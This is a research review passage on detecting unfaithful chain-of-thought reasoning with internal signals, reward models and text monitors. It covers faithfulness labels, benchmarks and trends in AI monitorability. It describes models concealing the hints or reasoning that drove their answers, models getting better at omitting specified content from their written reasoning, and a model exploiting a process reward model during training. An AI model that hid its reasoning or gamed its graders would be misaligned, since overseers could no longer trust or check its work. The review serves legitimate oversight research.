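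CIE-Scorer improves on Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, the earlier method that classifies attribution graphs. It traced less than 40% as many tokens and used about half the memory. The older method ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, and CIE-Scorer had a higher F1 on the other two (71.5 against 66.7 and 72.8 against 62.8). CIE-Scorer transferred well between some subjects, but its F1 fell by more than half in most transfers to or from algebra.

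### The Jacobian lens and VERITAS

A second detector, VERITAS, doesn't build attribution graphs. It reads activations with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens often gives meaningless results in earlier layers, which may represent a concept differently from the last layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by first translating the activation:

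$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big) .$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Averaging it over many tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. The lens multiplies the activation by this matrix, then applies the model's usual final steps, the rescaling "norm" and the matrix $W_U$, to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

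Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, a reading shows what an activation tends to lead to, which may differ from its effect in a particular answer. Some outside researchers expect the lens to miss concepts and produce false positives, and consider it more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

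Wang, He and colleagues published VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026). VERITAS divides each chain into five equal phases. For each layer, it averages the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses within each phase. Wang and colleagues took questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, and calculated the average difference between the two chains' activations for each layer and phase. They then chose a few words, which they call anchors, whose lens directions were closest to that difference.

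For a new chain, VERITAS computes the cosine similarity $r_{\ell,p,w}$ between the average activation at layer $\ell$ in phase $p$ and the lens direction for anchor $w$. It summarises these similarities in three sets of features:

| Feature set | Calculation | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Weighted average of $r_{\ell,p,w}$ over the anchors for each layer and phase | Where the anchors are strong |
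| Profile | Average of $r_{\ell,p,w}$ for each anchor, over the layers and phases that selected it | Which anchors are strong |
| Dynamics | Cosine similarity between successive changes in $r$, from layer to layer or phase to phase | Whether the anchors keep changing in the same direction |

A logistic regression then uses all the features to classify the chain. The table shows its balanced accuracy with activations from Qwen3-4B and from Llama 3.1 8B. The first row is for BonaFide, a set of chains in which a model followed a misleading hint.

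| Dataset | VERITAS, Qwen3 | Best baseline, Qwen3 | VERITAS, Llama | Best baseline, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 85.2% | 81.9% | 88.4% | 78.9% |
| AQuA | 76.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 67.7% |
| LogiQA | 71.9% | 70.9% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.8% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 70.9% |
| HLE-Bio | 64.1% | 55.2% | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Average | 74.9% | 65.5% | 73.7% | 64.4% |

The averages in the baseline columns are for the best single method, which for Qwen3 was tracking the answer's probability through the chain and for Llama was a probe on the last token. VERITAS was weakest on HLE-Bio, which has only 161 chains, fewer than the features in the full version of VERITAS (554 for Qwen3 and 445 for Llama).

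Part of VERITAS's lead over the probes arises because Wang and colleagues gave faithful and unfaithful chains equal total weight when training VERITAS but not when training the probes. In BonaFide, 87.5% of chains are unfaithful, so a probe trained without this weighting tends to label too many chains unfaithful, which lowers its balanced accuracy. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and by that measure one Qwen3 probe did slightly better on BonaFide than the full version of VERITAS (89.8% against 88.3%). Averaged over all five datasets, though, VERITAS still led the last-token probe by about 11 points for Qwen3 and 5 for Llama.

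The language-model judges in this comparison were also weak. They had 7 and 8 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, and the Llama judge averaged 50%, which is chance level.

A bigger problem is that VERITAS usually doesn't examine the model that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, but Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded how that model processed it. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the four models that wrote the FaithCoT-Bench chains and Qwen3-4B isn't, yet Qwen3's activations gave slightly better results on those four sets (72.3% against 70.1%). VERITAS therefore seems to detect a property of the text that affects how another model processes it, which could be useful but isn't a mismatch between the text and the computation that produced it.

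The transfer results are also weaker than they look. A detector trained on one FaithCoT-Bench set and tested on another kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy, for a score of roughly 62–65%. Random guessing scores 50%, which would count as keeping about 70% of the original balanced accuracy.

### What do the labels measure?

A detector can only learn faithfulness if its training labels measure faithfulness. FaithCoT-Bench contains more than 1,000 reasoning chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts read each question, chain and answer and judged whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, without examining activations or rerunning the model. Shen, Wang and colleagues say that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, so the experts relied on visible signs.

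Four of the eight signs, such as explaining only the points in the answer's favour, suggest that the model chose the answer first and then justified it. The other four, such as skipping a step, suggest a broken chain of reasoning. The experts are instructed not to treat a mistake as a sign of unfaithfulness.

One published example shows how hard it is to detect a mismatch in a single answer. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes that it never stood for anything. That conclusion is correct and follows from the word's origin. Experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful because, in their view, it reversed an earlier step without explanation. Even if they are right, an abrupt change in the text doesn't show which information the model used.

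Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. But these figures measure agreement after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. They show that the experts could agree on labels, but not whether those labels match what happened inside the models.

BonaFide's labels are easier to defend as ground truth. According to Wang and colleagues, each question comes with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the dataset includes a reasoning chain only if its final answer matches the hint. A chain is faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source. The evaluation set has 1,016 chains on 541 questions.

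Here the experimenters planted a hint, so they know one likely cause of the answer. But once the answer has followed the hint, the label depends only on what the text acknowledges, so a careful reader who knows about the hint could label the chain without access to activations. The anchors that contributed most to VERITAS's Profile features on BonaFide include "text", "provided" and "statement", as we might expect from a detector that responds to discussion of supplied information.

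The evaluation is therefore circular for both datasets. Researchers want internal signals because text can be misleading, but they grade those signals against labels that come from text and behaviour. Suppose a model writes a convincing justification for an answer it reached some other way, and the experts label it faithful. A detector that correctly found the mismatch would be marked wrong. High scores show that a detector can reproduce the labels, but not that it can find cases the labels miss.

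### Are the detectors finding wrong answers?

The labels are also closely related to whether the answer is correct. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited the released FaithCoT-Bench data and found that 69% of the unfaithful chains end in a wrong answer, though the counts in the benchmark's own paper give 52%. They tested several ways to detect unfaithfulness, including removing steps, checking whether each step follows from earlier ones and mapping how the steps depend on one another. A language-model judge did better than knowing whether the answer was wrong, but none of these automatic measures did.

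The table gives AUROC for 633 chains from the benchmark's two open models. The step-removal score measures how much removing a step changes the probability of the answer.

| Signal | All answers | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 69.6% | – | – |
| Step removal, reversed | 65.1% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
| Judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 77.1% | 63.5% | 83.2% |

Among wrong answers, none of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the chain but not the correct answer, still detected some unfaithful chains but did much worse than on right answers. The experts probably knew whether each answer was correct, which may have influenced their labels. If so, the labelling is part of the reason unfaithful chains appear concentrated in wrong answers.

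Removing steps affected the answer less in chains labelled faithful than in those labelled unfaithful, so the step-removal score separated the two only when read in reverse. In theory, removing steps from a faithful chain should affect the answer more. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can often work out the answer again after losing a step, as in the pen problem. A chain written to justify a given answer may be harder to reconstruct. The score therefore measures how much the answer depends on the exact text, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

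This matters for CIE-Scorer and VERITAS because neither paper reports results separately for right and wrong answers. VERITAS averaged an AUROC of 70.6% on the four FaithCoT-Bench sets with Llama and 76.5% with Qwen3. These averages aren't directly comparable with the audit's pooled 69.6%, but they are close enough that recognising wrong answers could account for much of VERITAS's performance. VERITAS chooses its anchors by comparing chains on the same question, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the faithful chain may have reached the right answer and the unfaithful one a wrong answer.

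Angdembay and colleagues also trained separate probes for chains with right and wrong answers, using activations from the models that had written the chains. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains with wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 67%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the clear result was for chains with right answers, at about 70%. Neither model's probes transferred between right and wrong answers. The probes may have failed to transfer because the groups were small, with as few as 26 unfaithful chains. "Unfaithful" may also cover different failures that have no common internal sign.

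Researchers can also construct unfaithful chains instead of labelling them by hand. Angdembay and colleagues gave models the correct answer and told them to justify it. Probes could distinguish these chains from ordinary solutions in all seven models tested, but didn't work on the chains that experts had labelled. Telling a model to rationalise may therefore produce a different kind of text from the one researchers want to detect.

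They also collected chains in which a model first answered wrongly, then switched to the correct answer after a hint without mentioning the hint. Llama probes trained on such chains from mathematics problems transferred weakly to wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench (an average AUROC of 61.6% across layers), while Qwen probes did not. These labels are also flawed, because the hint may not have caused every switch. When the models tried the same problems again without a hint, they solved 59% of them.

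### Can an unmentioned hint act through the steps?

Researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought that omits a hint is unfaithful, even when the hint is known for certain to have changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many such chains are merely incomplete, because a model performs many operations in parallel and a short text can't report all of them. A chain might describe considerations that did affect the answer but omit the hint that made the model give them so much weight.

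They tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests of faithfulness to these chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B with a hint attributed to a professor, the answer changed in about 20–40% of cases, and for the other two models, usually in less than 20%.

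In another test, researchers trained the model to forget one written step and then asked for the answer without a chain of thought. By this measure, at least half of the chains they could examine for Llama 3.2 3B had a faithful step. This standard is lenient because one influential step makes the whole chain count as faithful. The test also measures whether the answer depends on the knowledge in a step, and the model could rely on that knowledge without using the written step.

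Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question and kept the $n$ chains that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k} .$$

With the professor hint and $k=16$, this reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, it hardly rose as $k$ increased. They conclude that limited space partly explains the omissions with the professor hint, while the omissions with the other two hints look like genuine unfaithfulness.

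But the measure rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If 13% of the chains for every question mentioned it, a sample of 16 chains would have about a 90% chance of including a mention. The other 87% would still omit it, and a person reading one answer sees only one chain. The result shows that the model can report the hint, but it doesn't show that a particular chain without it is an honest summary.

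Zaman and Srivastava's causal argument is stronger. An unmentioned hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the steps the model writes, which can then affect the answer. Suppose a model chooses option C 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. If we remove the hint but keep the written steps it influenced, and the model chooses C 55% of the time, then 35 of the 60 percentage points passed through those steps. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints do act partly through the written steps, so the steps affect the answer even though they don't show why the model wrote them.

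A model may use every step in its chain to reach its answer, even though the chain leaves out the most important cause. A detector that gives the whole chain one label can't record both facts. Whether this counts as a mismatch depends on whether the user wants to know which steps the model used or why it favoured one answer in the first place.

These routes are hard to measure because an intervention can change the mechanism under study. If researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the chain that the hint influenced, the model sees a combination it might never have produced, and it may respond unusually. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply with a disguised harmful request and then refused at the start of its second sentence. The researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence. When they held attention fixed, the model mostly refused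 directly, but when attention could respond to the change, it went on complying.

A hint's influence may also be too spread out to locate. Macar and colleagues resampled chains many times in *Thought Branches* and found that unmentioned hints had a subtle, cumulative influence on the text, which persisted after the hint was removed. Suppose a hint raises the probability of an answer from 18% to 82% over 50 sentences, with each sentence adding equally to the log-odds. Each sentence would raise the probability by at most about 1.5 percentage points, so a detector that looked for one unfaithful step would probably find none.

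## Do internal signals catch what reading the text would miss?

One way to check a chain of thought is to have another model read it. This can be a text monitor, usually a general-purpose model with written instructions, or a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to grade reasoning steps. Both can check text from any model, even one whose activations only its developer can see. Internal signals are worth the extra effort if they catch faults that these methods miss, or catch the same faults with less compute.

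### Models trained to grade steps

A PRM is itself a language model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a design in which it reads the problem and the solution with a special token after each step. A small network converts the last layer's activation at that token into $r_t$, the probability that step $t$ is correct. The probability that step $j$ is the first wrong one is then

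$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t ,$$

and the probability that a solution contains no error is the product of all the $r_t$. Suppose a chain for the pen problem consists of 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 5 = 33, and the PRM gives these steps probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. The first error is then in the first step with probability 0.8 and in the second with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probability of no error is 0.18.

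A process reward model (PRM) resembles a correctness probe, but it uses its own activations instead of those of the model that wrote the solution. It therefore can't detect anything that the text doesn't show.

Collecting the labels takes a lot of human work. For PRM800K, a widely used training set, people judged each solution step by step and stopped at the first error. A less laborious method has a model continue the solution from each step and labels the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. But this measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, so a false step that the model usually corrects could get a good label.

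Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that stopping at the first error ignores later corrections. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks reasoning that was sound, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If $p_t$ is the probability that no error remains unresolved after step $t$, then

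$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t .$$

For example, a step with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0 lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.18. If the next step has a repair probability of 0.7 and a break probability of 0, $p$ rises again to about 0.75. Letting $p$ recover suits reasoning models, which often correct themselves, but a high $p$ no longer means that every earlier step was true.

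### ProcessBench

The standard test for these graders is ProcessBench, a set of solutions that various language models wrote to problems from four mathematics collections. Each solution has a label for the position of its first wrong step, or for having none. If $A$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader picks exactly the right step, and $C$ is the share of correct solutions that it passes, its score is

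$$F_1 = \frac{2AC}{A+C} .$$

A grader that passes everything scores zero because it finds no errors. The table gives the scores that *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports for its own PRM and several others.

| Grader | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Text monitor | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
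| GenPRM-7B | PRM | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Text monitor | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

When GPRM judges a step, it sees the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In one test, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the grader picked the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that turned out to be useful. Because GPRM uses the later steps, it needs a finished solution.

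The best PRM scores 12 points below o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The text monitors in the table all date from that year. Today's models are far better at mathematics, so they would probably score higher.

Few researchers have tested internal methods on ProcessBench, and the table includes no such methods. One obstacle is that the solutions come from many models, so an internal detector would have to run each text through the model that wrote it or use another model's activations, as VERITAS does. The AUROC figures for probes and attribution graphs also can't be converted into ProcessBench scores, because they measure how well a method ranks steps, not how often it finds the first error. So there is no direct evidence that internal signals find wrong steps better than a strong reader does.

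ProcessBench doesn't measure how useful a grader is. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) without any correctness labels, and it averaged only about 48 on the benchmark. But when they used it to choose the best of eight answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.0–60.8% for PRMs trained on labels. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the eight was correct would have given 69.1%.

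### Can a reader detect an unmentioned clue?

Reading the text can also reveal some unfaithful reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The researchers gave three models from 2025 a set of mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to each answer. The answers were integers and the problems were not multiple-choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation.

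OpenAI's o3 then read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the answers that relied on a clue and passed 96.2% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well on clues that the models could use without writing any steps. A chain of thought can therefore reveal that a model relied on a clue without mentioning it, presumably because the steps don't properly lead to the answer.

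The researchers also examined 21,272 chains with clues too complex for the model to use without writing out its steps. The model plausibly hid both the clue and the reasoning needed to interpret it in only three of them.

These conditions made it easier to tell from the text when a model had relied on a clue. The models couldn't solve the problems on their own, so an answer based on a clue came with a gap in the derivation. A model that could have solved the problem might write a sound derivation even if the clue decided its answer. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which might have made them more open about doing so.

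### Eight methods on seven tasks

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues looked for questions that a reader finds hard. They compared eight methods on seven main tasks, six with Qwen3-32B and one with Gemma 3 27B. Three methods were probes: a linear probe, an attention probe and a probe on sparse autoencoder features. A fourth, TF-IDF, classified each text by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The other four used GPT-5.2 as a text monitor, with or without a few labelled examples, to give either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100.

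Each method's score is the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it passed. A method that gets 80% of each right scores 0.64, and a coin flip scores 0.25. Each method was tested in-distribution, on data like its training examples, and out-of-distribution, on different kinds of question from those in its training data. The table summarises the out-of-distribution results.

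| The method must predict whether | Out-of-distribution result |
|---|---|
| the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Probes far ahead; text monitors worse than chance |
| Gemma, after many messages that its answer is wrong, will type a command to delete itself | Linear and sparse-feature probes ahead |
| a chain will raise or lower the confidence that the model later reports | All near chance; text monitors lost least |
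| the model agreed with a user because the user had stated an opinion | Probes and text monitors at chance; TF-IDF lost least |
| an answer depended on a professor's hint | Attention probe best |
| the answer is one that the model rarely gives | Most methods barely above chance |
| the chain is longer or shorter than usual for that prompt | Text monitors ahead; attention probe level with the strong ones |

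No method was best throughout. Internal signals had their largest advantage in predicting the end of reasoning, where every probe had an AUROC above 90%. The GPT-5.2 monitor almost always predicted that the model would stop soon, but the model did so in only half of the cases. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed this, since the monitor's scores had an AUROC of only 60–62% even in-distribution. There were only 58 test cases, however.

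For Gemma's deletion command, by contrast, the probes and the scoring monitors had similar AUROCs. The probes did better mainly because their cut-offs suited the test data.

The two tasks about opinions and hints come closest to testing faithfulness. When the user had stated an opinion about a moral dilemma, a linear probe scored 0.81 in-distribution and the best text monitor scored 0.83. Both fell to about chance on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. A simple measure of how undecided the model was during its reasoning had an AUROC of 83% on the sarcasm questions, so a successful detector might be responding to hesitation.

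With the professor's hint, text monitors scored 0.77 on in-distribution data, while the probes scored 0.60–0.66. On everyday physical questions, the attention probe scored 0.67, while the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF to 0.40. This is the study's best evidence that activations can reveal an influence that a reader misses, but it comes from only 20 new questions.

Ivanova and colleagues made the hint task harder by using only hints that pointed to the right answer. When they had allowed wrong hints, text monitors reached an AUROC above 96%, often by only checking whether the answer was correct. Many earlier tests of faithfulness used wrong hints, so their detectors could have relied on the same check.

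Including two additional tasks, the best trained method beat the best use of GPT-5.2 on six of nine. But one of the trained methods, TF-IDF, uses only the text, and it was among the strongest by median out-of-distribution score, along with the attention probe. Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from training examples. There were 46,160 of these for predicting the end of reasoning, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most. To isolate the value of internal signals, researchers would need to fine-tune a language model on the same labelled texts and compare it with the probes.

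One additional task was to choose which earlier sentences to keep when shortening a chain. Keeping the sentences that received the most attention from the latest one worked well for preserving the model's predictions for the next sentence. It worked less well for preserving the answer, because attention favoured recent text and often missed an early sentence with a key result. The other task was to estimate how undecided the model was at a given sentence. The attention probe explained 42% of the variation in-distribution, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2 without examples, but on new datasets every method typically did worse than guessing the average.

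None of the nine tasks asks whether a step is correct.

### How many flags would be right?

A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare faults are. If a share $\pi$ of steps are wrong, and the detector flags a share $d$ of wrong steps and $f$ of correct ones, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} .$$

On GSM8K, the classifier built on attribution graphs flags 79.61% of correct steps when it catches 95% of wrong ones. If 80 of 1,000 steps were wrong, it would catch 76 of them but also flag about 732 of the 920 correct steps. Only about 9% of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 8% if steps were flagged at random. Someone using the classifier to decide which steps to check would still have to check 808 of the 1,000, although only about 2% of the steps it didn't flag would be wrong.

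The next table repeats the calculation for the same classifier on arithmetic and for METR's text monitor. The last column shows the result if only 1% of cases are faulty.

| Detector | Faults caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 920 | Flags that are right | If 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier, GSM8K steps | 76 | 732 | 9% | 1% |
| Graph classifier, arithmetic steps | 76 | 341 | 18% | 3% |
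| Text monitor, clue use in whole chains | 79 | 35 | 69% | 21% |

The text monitor performed far better, but it did a different task, and its figures count chains instead of steps. A closer comparison is o1-mini, which located the first error in 88.9% of flawed solutions and accepted 97.9% of correct ones on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. Among 1,000 solutions of which 80 were flawed, it would locate the first error in 71 and wrongly flag about 19 correct ones. These figures still count solutions instead of steps, and different models wrote the solutions, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

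False alarms also accumulate in long chains. Suppose a detector wrongly flags only 1% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. In a correct chain of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, it would raise at least one false alarm 76% of the time. For chains this long, a detector needs an extremely low error rate per step, or a way to combine the scores of many steps into one judgment about the whole chain.

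### Access, computing cost and retraining

Internal methods need the model's activations, and usually its weights. Companies that sell access to a closed model normally provide only text, so outsiders can use these methods only on open-weight models or by arrangement with the developer. A PRM or text monitor also works on closed models, as long as the company shows the chain of thought.

If the model's activations are accessible, a linear probe takes by far the least compute of any detector. Llama 3.1 8B does roughly eight billion multiplications to process one token, and a probe on one of its layers adds 4,096, about one two-millionth as many. A text monitor has to run a second language model over the whole chain of reasoning, and attribution graphs take the most compute.

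Attention weights need far more memory as chains get longer, because each head produces a weight for every pair of tokens. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B produce about 51 billion weights, or roughly 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. One layer's activations for the same chain take about 80 megabytes. Software that runs models efficiently avoids storing the attention weights at all.

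Probes need labelled examples for each task and usually have to be retrained for each model, since models represent the same information differently. Even when a probe still ranks cases fairly well on new data, its cut-off may no longer work. In Ivanova and colleagues' follow-up task, the attention probe had an AUROC of about 60% on new questions but a combined score near zero.

A PRM can grade different models without retraining. Gadetsky and colleagues trained theirs in about five and a half hours on eight H200 processors without step labels, or about four and a quarter with them. But a PRM can also fail when the model it grades changes, especially if developers use its scores as a reward. In one of their experiments, a model exploited a PRM trained on human labels so quickly that training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The PRM trained without labels held up better but didn't eliminate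 the problem. A probe used as a reward could presumably fail in the same way if the model learned to produce activations that it scores highly.

### What developers use as models write less of their reasoning

Monitoring still relies mainly on text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers now commonly have a language model review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. The properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

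Internal signals may catch what reading the text would miss, partly because models do more reasoning without writing it down, a growth AISI measured with GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

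Developers report the same trend. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's November 2026 study linked the ability to solve problems without written reasoning to better initial training, so this ability is likely to grow as developers build better base models, even if nobody trains for it.

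Two points weaken the case for relying on readers alone. METR's strongest result concerned clues that models in 2025 could use only by writing out steps, and newer models may be able to use some of them without doing so. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) also show in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that hidden computation can determine an answer while the written reasoning gives a plausible justification for it.

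Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from mainly seeking a full account of how neural networks work to concentrating on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

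Anthropic wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention, and to find out after an incident why the model acted as it did. These aims differ from grading reasoning steps, so a monitor can be useful for them even if it can't tell that 3 × 12 = 38 is wrong.

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. They concluded that current oversight methods are likely to erode unless developers act, and they recommend investing in newer techniques as fallbacks. It is still uncertain how well those fallbacks would work, since AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.
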